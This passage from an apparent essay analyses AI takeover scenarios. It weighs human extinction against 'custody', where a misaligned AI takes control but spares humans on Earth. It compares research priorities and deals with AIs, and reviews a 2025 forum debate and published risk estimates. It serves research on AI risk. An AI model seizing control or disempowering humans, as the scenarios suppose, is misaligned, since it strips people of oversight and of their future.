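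The AI's expansion shows that space travel is possible, which rules out some reasons humans might have stayed on Earth. Humans could still have destroyed themselves, lost the necessary technology or decided not to go. Everyone would have had to keep to a decision not to go, because a single group that left could settle the galaxies on its own. Hanson and colleagues argue that, without wide coordination, local restraint rarely stops expansion over large areas, because the groups that do expand come to occupy most of the territory.

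On a linear view, the expected loss also changes little if there is a high chance that humans would have stayed at home. If we ignore rivals and assume that humans had a 2.5 percent chance of settling space, with a future worth 0.1 on average if they did, then h is 0.0025 and keeping the whole Sun is worth 4 × 10^-18 of the expected future. For the Sun to be worth half of the expected future, the chance of settlement would have to be about one in ten billion billion, even if humans who stayed at home would have used all its light perfectly.

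## What does the answer change about priorities?

Many measures make both human survival and human control of space more likely. The value of custody matters most when people have to choose between the two, and a short calculation then shows how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

### A break-even rule

Let F be the share kept under custody, b the chance of the best feasible future and c the chance of custody. Extinction counts as zero, so the expected value of the future is b + cF. A measure that raises the chance of custody by y and lowers the chance of the best future by x changes this by yF − x. It is therefore worth taking only if

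y × F > x

Usually y comes from a lower chance of extinction. If some of the lost chance of the best future becomes a chance of custody, that part counts towards y too.

The table applies the rule to a measure that moves ten percentage points of probability from extinction to custody.

| F | Most it is worth paying, in points of the best future | If it costs half a point | If it costs 5 points | If it costs 9 points |
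|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-22 | 10^-21 | reject | reject | reject |
| 0.1 | 1 | accept | reject | reject |
| 0.8 | 8 | accept | accept | reject |

F is 10^-22 on the linear view if humanity keeps one solar system, and about 0.1 on the logarithmic view if it keeps Earth's sunlight. Using Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative score for common-sense utopia on a bounded view gives 0.8. If F is 10^-22, even turning certain extinction into certain custody wouldn't justify giving up a one-in-a-billion chance of the best future, but if F is 0.8, it would justify giving up almost any chance below 80 percent.

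An average of F across moral views belongs in the rule only for someone who thinks the stakes are equal on every view. F must also exclude the value of the AI's own projects when the same AI would otherwise have killed everyone. If F is negative, a measure that replaces extinction with custody does harm even if it takes no resources.

In practice, people would give up a chance of an ordinary human-run future. If that future is worth h, the condition becomes yF > xh. MacAskill puts h at 5 to 10 percent, which is far too high to change the conclusion on a linear view.

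### Preventing takeover or surviving it

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a misaligned AI takes over, and that a third of takeovers kill everyone while the rest end in custody. One research programme would lower the chance of takeover by one percentage point. Another would not change that chance but would halve the share of takeovers that kill everyone, perhaps by training AIs to care slightly about humans. The gains below assume that humans who keep control reach the best future.

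| F | One point less takeover | Half as many deadly takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-22 | 0.01 | 5 × 10^-24 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

The recommendation reverses when F is about 0.18. Above that, making takeover survivable does more good than cutting its probability by one percentage point, and at 0.8 it does more than eight times as much good. The exact threshold depends on what each programme could achieve, which nobody knows.

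On a linear view, the second programme isn't worth anyone's time if it saves only the solar system. If a year of work by everyone in AI safety lowers the chance of takeover by one percentage point, one second of that work is worth about 3 × 10^-10 of the best future, which is trillions of times the value of saving the solar system.

Training an AI to care about humans could still matter on this view if it led to a larger gift. If the training raised by one percentage point the chance that an AI which took over would give humans a thousandth of everything, it would add 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.001, or three millionths, of the best future's value. Lowering the chance of takeover by 0.0003 percentage points would add the same amount. So a total utilitarian who works on this should care much more about how generous the AI would be with galaxies than about whether it would spare Earth.

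Making takeover survivable might lead developers to take more risks. If F is 0.8, halving the share of takeovers that are deadly would still be worthwhile unless it made takeover about 12 percentage points more likely. If F is 0.1, an increase of just over half a percentage point would cancel the benefit, and on the linear view any measurable increase would.

Deals with AIs could serve either purpose. If people pay an AI to reveal its goals instead of attempting a takeover, they make takeover less likely, which is good whenever F is below 1. If they promise not to resist in return for being left in peace on Earth, they give up control to make survival more likely, and whether that is wise depends on F.

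### Slowing down or racing

The argument for racing is that people are dying now, and advanced AI might cure the diseases that kill them. It is most persuasive to people who, like Barnett, reject the longtermist argument for delay. Someone who cares only about people alive today has to weigh the deaths during a delay against the deaths that more care would prevent.

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Suppose a year's delay costs those people everything they would have gained from advanced AI, and keep the 30 percent chance of takeover with a third of takeovers deadly. For people now alive, let death count as 0, life with an aligned AI as 1, and life under custody as F. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of takeover by more than

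- 0.5 points if custody is no better than death (F = 0)
- 1.4 points if custody is nearly as good as keeping control (F = 0.8)
- 2 points if custody is just as good (F = 1).

The better custody would be for people now alive, the stronger their case for racing. But even if they would lose nothing under custody, the chance that a takeover kills them can make a delay worthwhile.

If future people count, the deaths during one year are a negligible part of the total. On a linear view, a year's delay also loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, but lowering the chance of takeover by a little more than one in ten billion would make up for that. The risk that humanity dies out from another cause during that year matters much more. At Newberry's upper limit for natural extinction, 1 in 87,000 a year, the delay has to lower the chance of takeover by about 0.0008 percentage points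 to be worthwhile. If war and engineered diseases raise the yearly risk to 0.1 percent, it has to lower it by 0.07 percentage points.

On an impartial view with an F of 0.8, that last figure rises to about 0.18 points. This is still far below what people concerned only with the living would demand, so a low limit on value gives little support to racing. The disagreement is mostly about whether future people count. It also depends on whether the year would be well used, since a delay that doesn't make AI safer has only downsides.

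### A small secure future or a large uncertain one

Now suppose humans can accept guaranteed custody, perhaps by agreement with AIs they expect to become more powerful. If they refuse, they have a chance p of keeping control and reaching the best future, and otherwise an AI takes over. If every takeover kills everyone, they should accept when F is greater than p.

But humans might also survive a takeover they had tried to prevent. If a fraction s of takeovers end in custody anyway, refusing is worth p + (1 − p)sF, so humans should accept only if

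F > p / (1 − (1 − p)s)

| Chance of keeping control after refusing | F needed to accept, if takeover kills everyone | F needed to accept, if two-thirds of takeovers end in custody |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.96 |

Someone with an F of 0.8 should accept at even odds, and someone with an F of 0.1 should refuse. The last column also shows that work to make takeover survivable weakens the case for settling early. This assumes that custody after a failed attempt to keep control would be as good as custody by agreement, but an AI that had just won a fight might leave people less or trust them less.

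People who disagree about F might agree on what to ask for. On a linear view, a reliable promise of one percent of all galaxies would be worth 0.01, compared with 10^-22 for Earth alone. It would also satisfy almost anyone who thinks value has a low limit. If refusing the offer meant either getting everything or going extinct, a total utilitarian would refuse whenever the chance of getting everything was above one percent. But if humans were likely to lose anyway, a total utilitarian would have good reason to bargain for galaxies, while people who think value has a low limit would care more about whether the AI would keep its promise.

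Custody would also leave people no way to undo their acceptance. If they later decided that F was 10^-22, they would believe they had traded away nearly everything.

### The 2025 forum debate

During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025, users debated a closely related choice: whether extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". They marked on a slider how strongly they agreed or disagreed that reducing extinction risk should come first, and could add a comment. They also published essays. MacAskill and four other invited guests, Tyler John, Michael St Jules, Andreas Mogensen and Greg Colbourn, answered questions in a written symposium.

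The organiser's round-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as a picture of the slider. Among 45 people who explained their positions in the discussion thread, 28 leaned against putting extinction first, 16 leaned towards it and one was exactly in the middle. They may not be typical of voters, since anyone could vote without commenting. The organiser advises in *Propose a debate topic* (2026) that a good statement is likely to split the forum, so a divided vote isn't surprising.

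The votes are hard to interpret because a footnote defined "our" as all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AIs. MacAskill pointed out that an AI could kill every human without causing extinction in this sense, so most work on AI safety counted as improving futures, although people usually present it as preventing extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted this and put himself at 86 percent disagreement. He thought the danger of all intelligent life ending came mostly from future war. Another voter ignored the footnote and agreed fairly strongly.

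The organiser later proposed counting a takeover by AIs without consciousness or moral value as extinction. The definition would then depend on whether the AI has morally valuable experiences, which nobody knows how to test. Custody would still count as survival, because humans would survive. But the organiser also noted that when people compare a small population living on Earth for a fairly short time with a future that fills the galaxy, they often treat the former as extinction. On a linear view, the value of custody is nearly as close to zero, even if it lasts a billion years.

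MacAskill suggested asking instead which of four aims should come first:

- making sure there is a future for intelligent life from Earth
- making human-controlled futures better
- making AI-controlled futures better
- making human-controlled futures more likely.

This separates the choices that the slider combined. Making takeover survivable belongs to the third aim and preventing it to the fourth, so people who voted the same way could disagree completely about which to do. The break-even rule helps decide between them. Moving one point of probability from extinction to custody is worth F, while moving one from custody to the best future is worth 1 − F. The first is worth four times as much as the second if F is 0.8, but only a ninth as much if F is 0.1.

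Several voters thought that what people could achieve mattered more than these values. One said that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable, and agreed at 50 percent. Another disagreed at 93 percent because so few people work on steering towards a worthwhile future that those who do might have a lot of influence. Some of those who disagreed most strongly feared that the future would contain more suffering than good, which would make survival a doubtful aim.

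A forum user, jackva, doubted that the question was worth a public debate. Jackva argued that few measures predictably affect only one of the two aims, survival and a better future, and that talk of trading extinction against other losses could put off people who would otherwise support work on both. Another contributor thought that measures which only improve the future looked less promising than those which also make survival more likely. They are probably right about most current work, such as trying to stop AIs from taking over. The objection is weaker for a deal that gives up space in return for safety, because the two aims clearly conflict there.

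### What published risk estimates count

Two people can agree on how likely custody is and still publish very different estimates of the risk from AI, because one counts custody as survival and the other counts it as doom. By Nesov's estimates, the chance of doom is 20 percent if doom means only extinction, and 98 percent if it also includes permanent disempowerment (77 percent) and something worse (1 percent).

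The same forecast also gives very different expected values depending on F. If we treat the remaining 2 percent as the best feasible future and the 1 percent as worth nothing, the expected value is 0.02 when F is 10^-22 and about 0.64 when F is 0.8. A single probability of doom from him would leave out the information needed to calculate either number.

Greenblatt also separates the outcomes, but his 25 percent is the chance of extinction if misaligned AIs take over. To compare it with an overall risk of extinction, we have to multiply it by the chance of a takeover. If that chance is 30 percent, the result is 7.5 percent, plus any risk from other causes. A participant in the March 2025 debate guessed that a third of takeovers would kill nearly all humans within a century, which would give 10 percent with the same chance of takeover.

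Others in that debate seemed to disagree far more. Barnett gave about a 1 percent chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century, and Moorhouse thought the chance was well below that. Another participant put the chance of extinction within five years at more than 50 percent unless people intervened. Much of this gap exists because they were estimating the chances of different events. If an AI killed everyone and went on to settle the galaxies, the third participant would count that as extinction, but Barnett and Moorhouse would not.

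Forethought's Better Futures essays deliberately group human extinction with misaligned AI takeover. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) treats both as risks of "roughly zero-value futures", and *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* mentions permanent disempowerment by "valueless AIs" alongside the failure to survive. When a reader of the LessWrong post of the same title asked about the risk, MacAskill replied that his illustrative figure of 20 percent covered all near-zero futures. His own estimate was a little lower, and neither number is a forecast of human extinction.

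In *Supplement*, MacAskill (2026) builds this grouping into a model that multiplies Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, by Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The grouping is reasonable on a linear view, where custody is a near-total loss. But someone who thinks custody keeps 0.8 of the value has to count it as surviving, so the probability of surviving in this model is partly a moral judgement. If the chances of human control, custody and extinction are 70, 20 and 10 percent, Surviving is 0.7 for someone with the linear view and 0.9 for someone who thinks custody keeps most of the value, although they expect the same events.

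A comment on LessWrong suggests the choice of categories can also bias the forecasts. People who want to believe that humanity survives may put too much probability on custody, because it lets them predict survival without explaining how humans would keep any power. The comment proposes leaving custody out as an exercise, so forecasters have to choose between extinction and a future in which humans really share control.

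That may be a useful check on wishful thinking, but a forecast that doesn't separate custody from extinction isn't enough to work out how much value is at risk. Suppose someone reports a 20 percent chance of a near-zero future, counting only AI takeover. On a linear view, the expected loss is 20 percent of the best future's value, whatever the mix of extinction and custody. If F is 0.8, the loss is 20 percent if every takeover kills everyone, about 9 percent if two-thirds end in custody, and 4 percent if all of them do.
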